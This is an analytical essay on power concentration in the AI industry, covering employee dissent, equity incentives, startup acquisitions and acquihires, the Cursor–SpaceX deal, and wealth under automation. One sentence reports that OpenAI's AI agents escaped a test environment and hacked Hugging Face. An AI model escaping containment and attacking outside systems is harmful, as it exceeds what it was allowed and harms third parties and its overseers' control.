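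*What should you do next?* also reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained "meaningful clarifications and commitments". If any of these commitments limited the company's political spending, that would be a rare example of employees reducing its power. But 80,000 Hours does not describe the commitments, and clarifications alone would not limit what the company can do.

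In the largest recent campaign, on 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 people at the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI that automates AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of such work. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By early August, the statement had 1,324 signers, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

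Unlike Google's protesters, these employees were not opposing their employers. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Support from company leaders makes the request more likely to succeed, but also makes it hard to tell how much the other signers influenced their employers.

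The request was modest enough for people with very different views to support it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the signers for asking for the ability to slow down later instead of a slowdown now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google employee thought deliberately controlling the pace might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned response would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the startup Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else does too, which helps when each person is waiting for the others.

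The statement did not oblige any company to change its conduct, let alone give up power. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but Altman attributed this to an incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If governments build the tools the signers want, concentration could fall or rise. A limit on only the most advanced models would give smaller rivals time to catch up, but a limit that was expensive to comply with could keep them out of the market.

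### How shares and contracts affect dissent

Insiders who have influence may still be reluctant to use it. Employees at AI companies usually receive part of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs in stages. Suppose a researcher's shares are worth $4 million and vest equally over four years. If she left after one year, she would lose $3 million. If she thinks publicly criticising the company at that point carries a 20% risk of dismissal, speaking out costs her $600,000 on average, not counting lost salary.

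If the share price then rises fourfold, the same criticism costs her $2.4 million. Dissent costs her more as the company becomes more successful, which is also when people worried about its power would most want her to speak. Most of the benefit of speaking would go to others, so she has a reason to keep quiet, like anyone else who can free ride.

This pressure eases once shares have vested and employees can sell them. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* treats the conflict of interest as worse at OpenAI and Anthropic than at publicly traded companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic staff could rarely sell their shares. Anthropic has since gone public, which lets its staff sell more often and may make them more willing to speak up and to leave.

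Until May 2024, OpenAI also pressured departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

After journalists revealed the practice, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not. It removed the promise not to criticize the company from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them. Kokotajlo kept his shares. Public criticism changed OpenAI's conduct in a way that made later criticism easier, so it may have increased insiders' influence more than a change to a single product would have.

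Other restrictions remained. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in a public letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The group asked AI companies not to prohibit criticism about risks and to support "a culture of open criticism". Unlike a promise not to criticise, which covers opinions based on public information, a confidentiality agreement covers a company's secrets. The company has good reasons to protect some of these, such as the details of a security weakness, but the agreement can also hide evidence that the public would need to judge the company.

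Who joins a firm and who stays may matter as much as any contract. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates worry about a firm's power and half of those 30 refuse to join. Then 15 of the 85 who join are worried, or about 18% instead of 30%. If five of the 15 later resign in protest, the share falls to 12.5%. Hirschman feared this loss of critics, and it gives worried people a reason to join and stay. But their views may change once they join. Some people warned 80,000 Hours that employees can come to take risks less seriously because of their colleagues, without hearing a good argument for doing so. It advises staying in close touch with people outside the firm and being financially ready to quit.

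Employees who own shares do not always stay quiet, as the 2023 OpenAI letter shows. OpenAI staff acted together within days when their demands also protected the company's value. Google staff succeeded when the contract they opposed was small, and the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* proposed a limit that would also bind their competitors. None of these campaigns asked a firm to give up a large part of its business while its rivals kept theirs. An employee who joins to make her firm less powerful would need colleagues willing to ask for that, even though it could reduce the value of their own shares. They would also need to act before AI does so much of the research that the firm no longer needs them.

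## Whether AI startups compete with the large firms or are absorbed by them

A researcher who does not want to strengthen a large AI firm by working for it can start a company instead. Whether her company weakens the large firms depends on what it sells, whose models it uses and who ends up owning it.

### The founder's choice

Suppose an employee leaves a large AI firm with a few colleagues, and investors are willing to back them. They could train their own models and compete with their old employer. They could pay to use a large firm's model and build a product with it, such as a tool for programmers. Or they could plan to sell the company to a large firm within a few years.

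In an invented example, a founder who competes with the large AI firms has a 5% chance of making $1 billion, which is worth $50 million on average. If she instead builds a startup to sell to one of them, she has a 60% chance of making $40 million, which is worth $24 million on average. She could reasonably choose the sale because she has only one career, and competing would leave her with nothing 19 times out of 20. Her investors can withstand more failures because they own shares in many startups. But they might also prefer the sale if training competitive models costs $2 billion and building the smaller company costs $20 million.

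A startup that rents a model from a large firm gives that firm part of its revenue. But if the startup can easily switch between models, the large firms have to compete for its business, so renting doesn't always strengthen them as a group. Selling the startup to one of them usually does, because the buyer gets the staff and often the technology. In both cases, the founder and her investors may do well, and customers may get a better product, without any new company learning to train leading models.

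### Starting a company in order to sell it

The chance of a buyout can make a company worth starting even if it could never survive on its own, according to *Entry for Buyout* (Rasmusen, 1988). Suppose an established firm earns 100 with no competitor. If a startup enters the market, the firm's profit falls to 40 and the startup earns 20. The startup costs 30 to build, so a founder who had to live on its profits would lose 10 and would not build it.

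But the two companies together earn only 60 while they compete. The established firm could earn 100 again by buying the startup and closing it. If the two sides split the extra 40 equally, the startup sells for 40, and its founder makes 10 after the 30 spent building it. The established firm keeps 60, compared with the 40 it earns while competing. Customers pay the same high price as before the startup entered, so they gain nothing from the 30 spent on it. Rasmusen compares such entry to blackmail, because the founder threatens to keep prices low until the established firm pays.

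Entry for buyout is less likely to work against several firms. If four firms share the 100, each earns 25. Suppose the startup's entry cuts each firm's earnings to 10 and again earns the startup 20. A firm that bought and closed the startup would gain 15 but have to pay at least 20, while the other three would each gain 15 without paying anything. Each firm would therefore rather another made the purchase. Rasmusen found that having several established firms, or several potential entrants, can discourage entry for buyout.

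Competition among large firms tends to encourage acquisitions when the buyer will use what it buys. Norbäck and Persson (2006), in *Entrepreneurial Innovations, Competition and Competition Policy*, modelled an inventor who can either enter a market or sell the invention to a company already in it. They found that stronger competition tends to make selling more profitable relative to entering. A company that misses out on the invention may lose customers to whoever gets it, so it may pay a lot to keep the invention from its competitors. Competition among large AI firms therefore makes them more likely to bid against each other for a startup whose work they can use, although it makes them less likely to buy one just to close it.

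The prospect of a sale can also increase the number of lasting competitors. Suppose investors would back 20 AI startups if large firms could not buy any of them, and four of those would become lasting competitors. If sales were allowed, investors might back 100. If more than four of the 100 became lasting competitors, the market would have more competition than without sales, even if the large firms bought dozens of the others. But if the extra 80 were all like the startup in Rasmusen's example, which could not survive alone, they would add no lasting competitors, and there would be fewer than without sales if any of the original four sold.

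### Buying a company for its people

An acquihire is the purchase of a company mainly to obtain its staff. A large firm could instead offer the staff jobs and pay the company's investors nothing, so it is not obvious why it would buy the company. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, suggest that buying a startup removes the other employer bidding for its staff. This would add to the large firm's monopsony power, which is the power to pay workers less because they have few other places to go.

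Suppose an engineer produces 10 at a startup and would produce 12 at a large firm. She enjoys the startup so much that working there is worth another 4 to her. The lowest wage either employer can pay her is 2.

| | Startup's investors | Engineer | Large firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large firm is interested | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| The large firm tries to hire her | 2 | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| The large firm buys the startup | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

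If a large firm tries to hire a startup's employee, it can offer her up to 12. The startup can keep her by paying 8, because she gets another 4 from enjoying her work there. If the large firm instead buys the startup for 8, it can pay her 2 and keep 2. She then gets 2 instead of the 12 in pay and enjoyment that competition would have given her. Total value also falls, because the work she loses was worth more to her than the extra output is to the firm.

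The model assumes that very few employers can make full use of the employee's skills. Bar-Isaac and colleagues point out that competition from other buyers would make acquihires less attractive. Several large AI firms want the most famous researchers, who can demand high pay before they agree to a deal, so the model probably fits lesser-known employees with unusual skills better. One of the studies they cite found that acquired employees at technology companies stayed 1.75 years on average, while similar people hired directly stayed 3.1 years. This would make sense if many of the acquired employees had preferred working at the startup.

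A large firm might also acquire people it can barely use. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, call this talent hoarding. In their model, two firms compete with each other and a startup works in an unrelated market, so neither firm would buy it to remove a competitor. Each firm privately knows whether it is a good or poor match for the startup's staff. One firm finds the startup first and can make an offer before the other.

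Suppose two large firms each earn 100 and a startup earns 20. If a well-matched firm bought the startup for its staff, that firm would earn 150 and its competitor would fall to 60. If a poorly matched firm bought it, that firm would earn 115 and its competitor would fall to 95. The startup's own business closes in both cases. The purchase by the poorly matched firm is wasteful because the buyer and the startup would have earned a combined 120 if they had stayed separate.

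The first firm may buy anyway. If it is a poor match for the startup and pays 20 for it, it ends up with 95. If it does nothing and has a 50% chance of facing a competitor that is a good match, it ends up with 60 or 100, an average of 80. With these numbers, a poorly matched firm should buy whenever that chance is above one in eight.

A firm that bought a machine for this reason could later sell or rent it to a competitor that could use it better. The firm cannot do this with employees, so they stay where they are less useful until they leave or lose their jobs. In a version of the model with recessions, hoarding always increases the hiring of startup staff and can also increase layoffs among them.

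Benkert and colleagues find that hoarding is most likely in markets with few competitors, especially when a challenger faces a dominant firm. It is less likely if firms bid at the same time or the startup can bargain hard. They expect their model to fit young, little-known companies best, and cite a US government report on smaller purchases by five large technology companies from 2010 to 2019. About 65% of those deals cost less than $25 million, and more than half of the startups had fewer than ten employees. The AI startups in the best-known recent deals were already famous, so several large firms could have bid for them at once. Hoarding may be more common in small, unreported purchases.

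### Closed products and missing investors

Evidence from the drug industry suggests that companies sometimes buy a competing project to stop it. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2020), in *Killer Acquisitions*, found that acquired drug projects had a 23.4% lower development rate when they overlapped with the buyer's own. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of all acquisitions in the industry, or about 50 a year, are killer acquisitions, in which the buyer ends the project to protect its existing profits. The effect was concentrated in markets with little competition. The journal version, *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), adds that a disproportionate number of these deals fall just below the thresholds for antitrust scrutiny.

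These figures may not apply to AI. Drugs go through formal trials, so researchers can see when a company stops developing one and which other drugs treat the same condition. A patent can also keep others from reviving an abandoned drug. If a large firm closes an AI product, former employees or other programmers can often build something similar. Closing a product is also weak evidence of why the buyer acquired the company. Facebook bought the file-sharing company Drop.io in 2010 and immediately shut down its service, but Benkert and colleagues treat the purchase as an acquihire because Facebook wanted Drop.io's chief executive.

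Purchases could also discourage investors from funding the next startup. Venture capitalists use the term "kill zone" for markets too close to a large firm's business for new companies there to be worth backing. In *Kill Zone* (2020), Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales explained how even high purchase prices could create one. In their model, early users might try a new platform because its technology is better, but switching takes effort. If they expect the established platform to buy the new one and adopt its technology, they can wait and get the improvement without switching. With few users, the new platform is worth less on its own and sells for less, so investors who foresee this put their money elsewhere.

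Kamepalli and colleagues examined nine large purchases of software companies by Facebook and Google. In the three years after a purchase, venture investment in similar startups fell by more than 40% relative to the software industry. Nine purchases are a small sample, however. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer studied many more in 2022 and found that funding for similar startups rose temporarily. The kill-zone model also depends on switching being hard. A programmer who can pick a different AI model from a menu has little reason to wait before trying a new one, so a kill zone is more likely around products that store a customer's records or take months to learn.

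### What happened to five AI startups

In a hire-and-license deal, a large firm hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. The licence fee gives the startup's investors a return, and the startup continues to exist, at least as a legal entity. The table lists four such deals, along with Meta's purchase of nearly half of Scale AI, which labels and prepares training data. Most of the sums come from press reports.

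| Startup | Large firm and sum | Who moved | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Microsoft, about $650 million | Two co-founders and most of about 70 staff | Turned from its chatbot, Pi, to selling AI to businesses |
| Character.AI, August 2024 | Google, $2.7 billion | Both founders and part of the research team | Kept its chatbots but stopped training its own large models |
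| Scale AI, June 2025 | Meta, $14.3 billion for 49% | The chief executive and a few colleagues | Lost work from Google and OpenAI, then cut 14% of its staff |
| Windsurf, July 2025 | Google, $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others | Sold its coding tool and joined another startup, Cognition |
| Groq, December 2025 | Nvidia, about $20 billion | The founder, the president and most of the staff | Kept its cloud service under a new chief executive |

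The Inflection and Character.AI deals most clearly support the fear that large firms will absorb startups. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build models that could compete with OpenAI's, and Character.AI had trained its own models. Within a few months of the deals, neither was trying to train the most advanced models. The Groq deal may matter more for competition in AI chips, because Groq had designed chips for running AI models and Nvidia was already the dominant supplier.

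The other two deals had mixed effects. Once Meta owned nearly half of Scale, competing AI firms had good reason not to share their training plans with Scale, and some moved their work to other data companies. The Windsurf deal left at least as many competing products as before. Cognition kept offering Windsurf's tool, while the people who went to Google helped it launch a coding tool, Antigravity, four months after the deal.

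Windsurf's other employees did less well than its leaders. Many expected little or nothing from Google's payment until Cognition bought the company three days later and promised all of them a share of the proceeds. Within a month, Cognition had laid off 30 of them and offered the rest money to leave. Their experience fits Bar-Isaac and colleagues' view that a deal can be good for investors and bad for ordinary staff, though the employees Google wanted also did very well.

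Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI, two years after Google brought him back, shows how short-lived the buyer's advantage can be. He joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. He left in 2021, when Google was slow to release products based on this work, and co-founded Character.AI. He returned to Google in 2024 through a licensing deal that valued his startup at $2.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* reports that his co-founder, Daniel De Freitas, and some of their researchers returned with him. Shazeer then helped lead development of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

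In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google to lead OpenAI's research on how to design models. He had been back at Google for less than two years, as The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* notes. Google still had its licence from Character.AI and his work on Gemini, which had helped it narrow OpenAI's lead. Shazeer moved to another large firm rather than returning to Character.AI, the startup he had left Google to build, which no longer trained large models.

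A startup that refuses to sell can still lose its people to large firms. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 20 former colleagues. It raised $2 billion that year at a valuation of $12 billion, before releasing a product. According to Verdict, Meta reportedly tried to buy the company and, after being refused, hired back Andrew Tulloch, one of the startup's co-founders. In January 2026, another co-founder, Luke Metz, and the chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, went to OpenAI. Meta also hired Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, after failing to buy that company.

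Such hiring can make other founders and investors more willing to sell. Bar-Isaac and colleagues show that a startup's owners will accept a lower price if the large firm can try to hire the staff after its offer fails, because the company may be worth much less without its staff. But startups also lose founders for other reasons. Three of the five co-founders of H Company, a French startup, left over "operational differences".

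### Cursor and its suppliers

Companies that supply a startup with models can restrict its access or become its competitors. Cursor, a tool for programmers, offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Its annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to about $4 billion in the year before its sale, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. In April 2026, it agreed to a partnership that let SpaceX either buy it for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX bought it in August, entirely with shares. AI Central calls this the largest startup exit on record, yet it diluted SpaceX's existing shareholders by only about 3%.

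Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and provide no new models before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave the company a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had admitted under oath that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, had broken them.

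OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the cutoff date of 12 November came, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and added its most capable model, Astra. The agreement also strengthened the rules on how SpaceX could use the models' output. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing.

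Cursor could probably have survived the cutoff. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI served only about 5% of Cursor's customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), and Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power for Claude in Cursor. By then, Cursor also belonged to one of the world's most valuable companies. A small startup that relied on one model would have had much less bargaining power.

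Suppliers can also react before a sale. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Founders who expect this have a reason to avoid buyers that compete with their main supplier, which leaves them fewer bidders and probably a lower price.

Open-weight models can make a startup less dependent on such suppliers. Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But Cursor told two US House committees investigating the use of Chinese models that it would explore phasing them out, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Without Chinese models, Cursor would depend more on American suppliers and on SpaceX's Grok.

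### Fewer founders with doctorates

Startups cannot compete with the large firms unless capable people keep founding them. The share of Americans with science or engineering PhDs who start companies has fallen by 38% since 1997, according to *Fewer Ph.D. Founders Threaten Startup-Led Innovation* (Åstebro, 2025), a summary of Åstebro's research with Serguey Braguinsky and Yuheng Ding. Åstebro also gives 38% as the fall in the share who either start or join a new company, so the exact fall for founders alone is uncertain.

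The number of founders may have changed much less. American universities awarded 45% more of these doctorates in 2017 than in 1997, so if the share of each year's graduates who went on to found companies fell by 38%, the number of founders would have fallen by only about 10% (1.45 × 0.62 ≈ 0.9). This is a rough calculation, since people may start companies many years after they graduate.

Åstebro attributes the decline to the growing amount that scientists have to know. A large firm can divide this knowledge among specialists, while the founder of a small company has to understand most of it herself. Founders also earn less than they used to and spend more time on administration. These changes began long before the AI boom and affected every scientific field, so the large AI firms cannot have caused most of them. The changes still help explain why a new PhD might choose a large firm even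 if she isn't afraid of missing her last chance. Åstebro suggests that AI could reverse part of the trend if it helps founders do work that once required a team of specialists.

### How many startups need to stay independent

Anthropic is the most successful AI startup to have stayed independent, though Google and Amazon own part of it. Mistral AI raised €1.7 billion in 2025 in a round led by ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines. The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence turned Meta down, but neither has yet shown that it can earn enough to survive.

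Examples like these cannot show whether competition or absorption is the usual result. Startups of all kinds often end in a sale, and Benkert and colleagues cite evidence that startups increasingly prefer sales to stock market listings. A high share of sales would be unsurprising even in a healthy AI market. The buyer also matters, because a sale can strengthen a small company, as when Cognition bought Windsurf, or a very large one, as when SpaceX bought Cursor while trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

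The share of startups that must stay independent for sales to help competition depends on how many startups exist only because investors hope to sell them. In the earlier example, investors would back 20 startups if large firms could not buy any, and four would become lasting competitors. If the prospect of a sale raises the number of startups to 100, sales help competition as long as more than 4% stay independent and compete. If it raises the number only to 25, more than 16% must do so. On these assumptions, a share above 16% would favour the optimists in both cases, and a share below 4% would favour the pessimists. If the share were in between, the two sides could still disagree about how many startups the hope of a sale had created.

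The hardest number to find is the four that would have survived without being sold, because nobody can observe a market where the large firms never bought any startups. Researchers could estimate it by comparing places or periods in which buying startups was easier or harder. They should follow every startup that raised, say, $100 million to train its own models, and check after five years whether it still did so. If they checked only whether a startup still existed and had not been bought, they would count Character.AI as an independent competitor to Google.

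## Whether the opportunity closes and whether a job at a large firm protects anyone

People who rush to join a large AI firm usually believe that they won't be able to get ahead later, and that a job there will protect them from whatever happens to everyone else. Whether the first belief is true depends on how long today's leading companies can stay ahead, and whether the second is true depends on what an employee owns and controls.

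### Why this oligopoly might last longer than earlier ones

New companies have often made people rich by growing quickly at the expense of old ones. While such a company is private, most of the gains go to its founders, early employees and private investors, so some of the biggest new fortunes go to people who were not already rich. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel call this "wealth churn". They think it would end once AI systems could do an entrepreneur's work, because investors could own these systems and leave them to their children. Some of the best investments might still be open only to large private investors. Private firms already hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

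Labour-replacing AI could also stop know-how from spreading through job changes. OpenAI lost its lead to a company that its former employees had founded. Copies of a model cannot resign and start a competitor, so a firm that relied on them for research would lose fewer of its methods through departures, though someone could still steal the model or imitate its output.

Trammell and Patel ask what would follow from full automation. They do not predict when it will arrive, so anyone choosing a job now has to estimate the date herself.

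### What ended IBM's dominance

Around 1970, IBM sold roughly 70% of the world's large computers. The US government sued it for monopolisation in 1969 and dropped the case 13 years later without breaking up the company. IBM also survived competition from Gene Amdahl, one of its leading designers, who left in 1970 and founded a company that sold cheaper machines able to run the same software.

The personal computer hurt IBM more. IBM launched a successful one in 1981, but to save time it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Other manufacturers soon copied the machine and bought the same two parts. Computers became cheap and interchangeable. Much of the profit went to Intel and Microsoft, and in 1993 IBM lost $8.1 billion.

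Something similar could happen to the large AI firms if models became interchangeable. Fortune (2026) argues that grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and gallium now limit the growth of AI more than talent or capital does. China refines about 99% of the world's gallium. If Fortune is right, the owners of these inputs could take much of the profit that AI companies expect to earn. Such shortages would also weaken the argument about careers, because a firm waiting for electricity gains little from hiring another researcher.

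Some readers of Laine's essay objected that "capital" would become too broad a word to be useful. A rare-earth refinery and an ice cream truck are both capital, but only the refinery would make its owner powerful. Laine answered that chip factories and power stations are capital too. Both points seem right. Owners as a group could gain from labour-replacing AI while the owners of a particular AI company lost. Someone who accepts Laine's premise therefore has a reason to own many kinds of assets, not just shares in their employer.

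Large firms can also buy the next scarce input. IBM owned part of Intel in the mid-1980s, but it sold the stake before Intel became far more valuable. Today's large AI firms have more money than IBM had then and may recognise the next bottleneck sooner, perhaps by using their own models. They already invest in power and chips.

In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, asked whether AI would turn out more like electricity or social media. An electricity company may have a local monopoly, but most of the benefits of electricity went to the people and businesses that used it. With social media, the platforms kept most of the profit. Imas thought much would depend on open models, because if they stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones, everyone will have AGI within months of its invention.

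In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht doubts that such followers can keep up. He argues that they are falling behind in access to chips and that Chinese companies seem to be abandoning open release. He also thinks even a short delay could matter where AI models compete directly, as in financial trading.

IBM's history gives some reason to expect that a new product will eventually weaken today's leaders. But people founded Intel, Microsoft and the companies that copied IBM's computer. If Trammell and Patel are right, the founders of the next such companies could be AI systems that the large firms already own, so the comparison with IBM is most useful for the years before full automation.

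### Whether people can still earn their way in

Someone who misses the present boom could still save and invest later if her work continued to pay. But Trammell and Patel expect the labour share, the share of income that goes to workers, to fall towards zero after full automation. Until now, more capital has usually made workers more valuable because it has needed people to use it. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. Robots that needed no workers would remove this limit.

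In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that labour's share of income can fall to zero only if machines replace people perfectly in every task or capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. He considers both assumptions extreme. In the second case, the return on each new machine has to stay high enough to attract savers, however many machines there are. Rapid progress makes this harder because it quickly makes old machines obsolete. If savers want to earn 4% a year, a machine that loses 10% of its value each year has to bring in 14%. If better models make it lose 40%, it has to bring in 44%.

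Albrecht thinks the labour share could plausibly fall a long way before it settles. A fall from 60% to 30% would be a huge change, but workers would still earn wages and could still save. In *You are not a horse*, he objects that predictions of a jobless future depend entirely on the claim that AI will eventually replace people perfectly.

Imas argues that people will keep paying for services where they value another person's involvement, such as care, teaching, therapy and hospitality. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?*, which reproduces the opening of his essay, includes the example of a coffee chain that is hiring more baristas and removing some automation.

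A model by Trammell in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* shows how such services could come to dominate spending, even if people could live very well without them. Let *K* be the amount of machine-made goods and suppose that they provide a total benefit of

10(1 − e^(−*K*))

An extra unit is then worth 10e^(−*K*), which falls quickly as *K* grows. If prices are proportional to these values, total spending on machine-made goods is proportional to 10*K*e^(−*K*). The supply of human services does not change, so suppose spending on them stays at 0.3 on the same scale.

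| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Spending on them | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 8% |
| 3 | 1.49 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 99% |

People have ten times as many machine-made goods in the last row as in the first, but these goods have become so cheap that nearly all spending goes to human services.

Trammell does not expect this to happen, because the model leaves out new products. Commenting on Imas's essay, he pointed out that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors kept giving them other things to buy. Imas replied that performers are a tiny part of the category he has in mind, and that rich people today still choose human services despite the huge range of machine-made goods. He accepts that the labour share might shrink but thinks it will remain substantial.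 Who is right depends on whether AI can keep inventing things that people would rather buy than another person's time.

Even if Imas is right, the opportunity could close for many people. A carer's wages might cover her rent but leave too little to invest, especially if millions of former office workers are competing for the same jobs.

Economists as a group expect much less disruption than people who fear a permanent underclass. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports predictions from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, made between October 2025 and February 2026. The median prediction in each group was substantial progress in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year.

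The survey also asked people to imagine that AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that, in that case, economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050. They expected the richest tenth's share of wealth to rise from 71.2% to 80%.

These forecasts suggest that paid work would survive rapid progress, but they do not show whether outsiders could still become rich. The richest tenth could own 80% of all wealth whether the same families stayed in that group for a century or new ones kept replacing them. The economists are also uncertain. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) reports that economists have begun to take the threat more seriously, and Lichtenberg's *‘We are driving in the fog’* (2026) reports that hundreds of them admit they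 have little to guide them on AI.

### Taxes, courts and ownership

The American government still has far more power than any AI company. Leicht notes that it could tax the leading laboratories, take them over, or stop automation by law. The Trump administration has already used export controls against Anthropic, in a 2026 dispute over cybersecurity. According to Leicht, this effectively cut off global access to the company's best model.

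Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive in an economy that no longer needs workers, although some people expect governments to lose interest in their citizens at that point. They also think redistribution should become easier in one respect while democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage them to work and start companies, and this reason would disappear if machines did both. But capital can move abroad to avoid taxes, and a government with a robotic army would have less to fear from a revolt.

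Redistribution would reduce how much people lose by missing the boom, but it would also make a job at a large AI firm less valuable. If voters decided to tax AI fortunes, shares in a few famous companies would be an obvious place to start. Patel told Imas and Trammell that having a small number of leading laboratories gives the government a clear political target, and cited the government's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. That law lets the government direct private industry.

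An insider's wealth also depends on courts and company records. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises an argument by Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, that it is contradictory to imagine AI powerful enough to do everything while property law stays the same. If AI made it easy to forge documents and recordings, even an honest court might struggle to establish who owned what. A total collapse of property rights would not help outsiders get ahead, but it would leave insiders without the protection they had expected from their wealth. States have strong reasons to prevent such a collapse, and Laine himself expects them to remain the most powerful institutions.

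### What an employee owns and controls

Leicht thinks employees of the AI labs have the least to fear, because they own valuable shares and work in an exceptionally dynamic job market. Whether he is right depends on what they need protection from. High wages and shares can protect them from poverty. Voting rights, or the ability to stop the company's work by leaving, might let them influence what the company does.

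Suppose a researcher has earned $1 million a year at a company worth $1.5 trillion and owns $5 million of its shares outright. She is rich, but she owns only 1/300,000 of the company. If 5,300 employees each owned as much, together they would own less than 2%. That would not give them control even with full voting rights, which Anthropic's ordinary employees do not have.

An employee's ability to withhold work does not depend on her shares. A new recruit who is the only person able to fix a failing training run may have more influence for a week than a colleague with $20 million. But once a model can fix the run, the recruit loses this influence even if the company keeps paying her.

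An employee dismissed by a large AI firm would lose her wages but keep her vested shares, which could rise in value if the firm needed fewer people. Similarly, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* that Wall Street economists find that the households most exposed to AI tend to own enough shares to offset some of the loss.

But an employee who keeps most of her savings in her employer's shares could lose her job and her savings together. IBM had long avoided layoffs, and many of its employees expected to stay for life. Its workforce shrank from about 405,000 in 1985 to about 220,000 in 1994, and its share price fell by about three quarters between 1987 and 1993. Joining the dominant firm in their industry had not protected these employees, though those who had sold their shares early and bought other investments did much better. Anthropic's employees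 can now do the same, though there are limits on when they may sell.

Citizenship may protect people in ways that a job cannot. Leicht is most worried about countries without a leading AI company, because their governments have none to tax or regulate. An American cook can vote for a government that could tax Anthropic, but an engineer from one of those countries who works at Anthropic on a visa can't vote in US elections and may have to leave the United States if she loses her job.

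### How the advantage shrinks

Some things that people want from wealth are available only to a few. Suppose a city has 1,000 houses by the sea. If 500 people with $20 million each want one, they can all buy one, perhaps for $3 million. If 10,000 people that rich want one, the price could rise close to $20 million, and nine in ten of them would still miss out. They would have as many dollars as before, but $20 million would no longer guarantee a house by the sea.

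Late recruits may also receive much less. If a company worth $1 trillion reserved a tenth of its shares for employees, they would hold an average of $20 million each if there were 5,000 of them, and $2 million each if there were 50,000. Someone who joined a company when it was worth $15 billion could have seen her shares rise a hundredfold by the time it was worth $1.5 trillion. For someone who joined at $1.5 trillion to see the same rise, the company would have to reach $150 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year.

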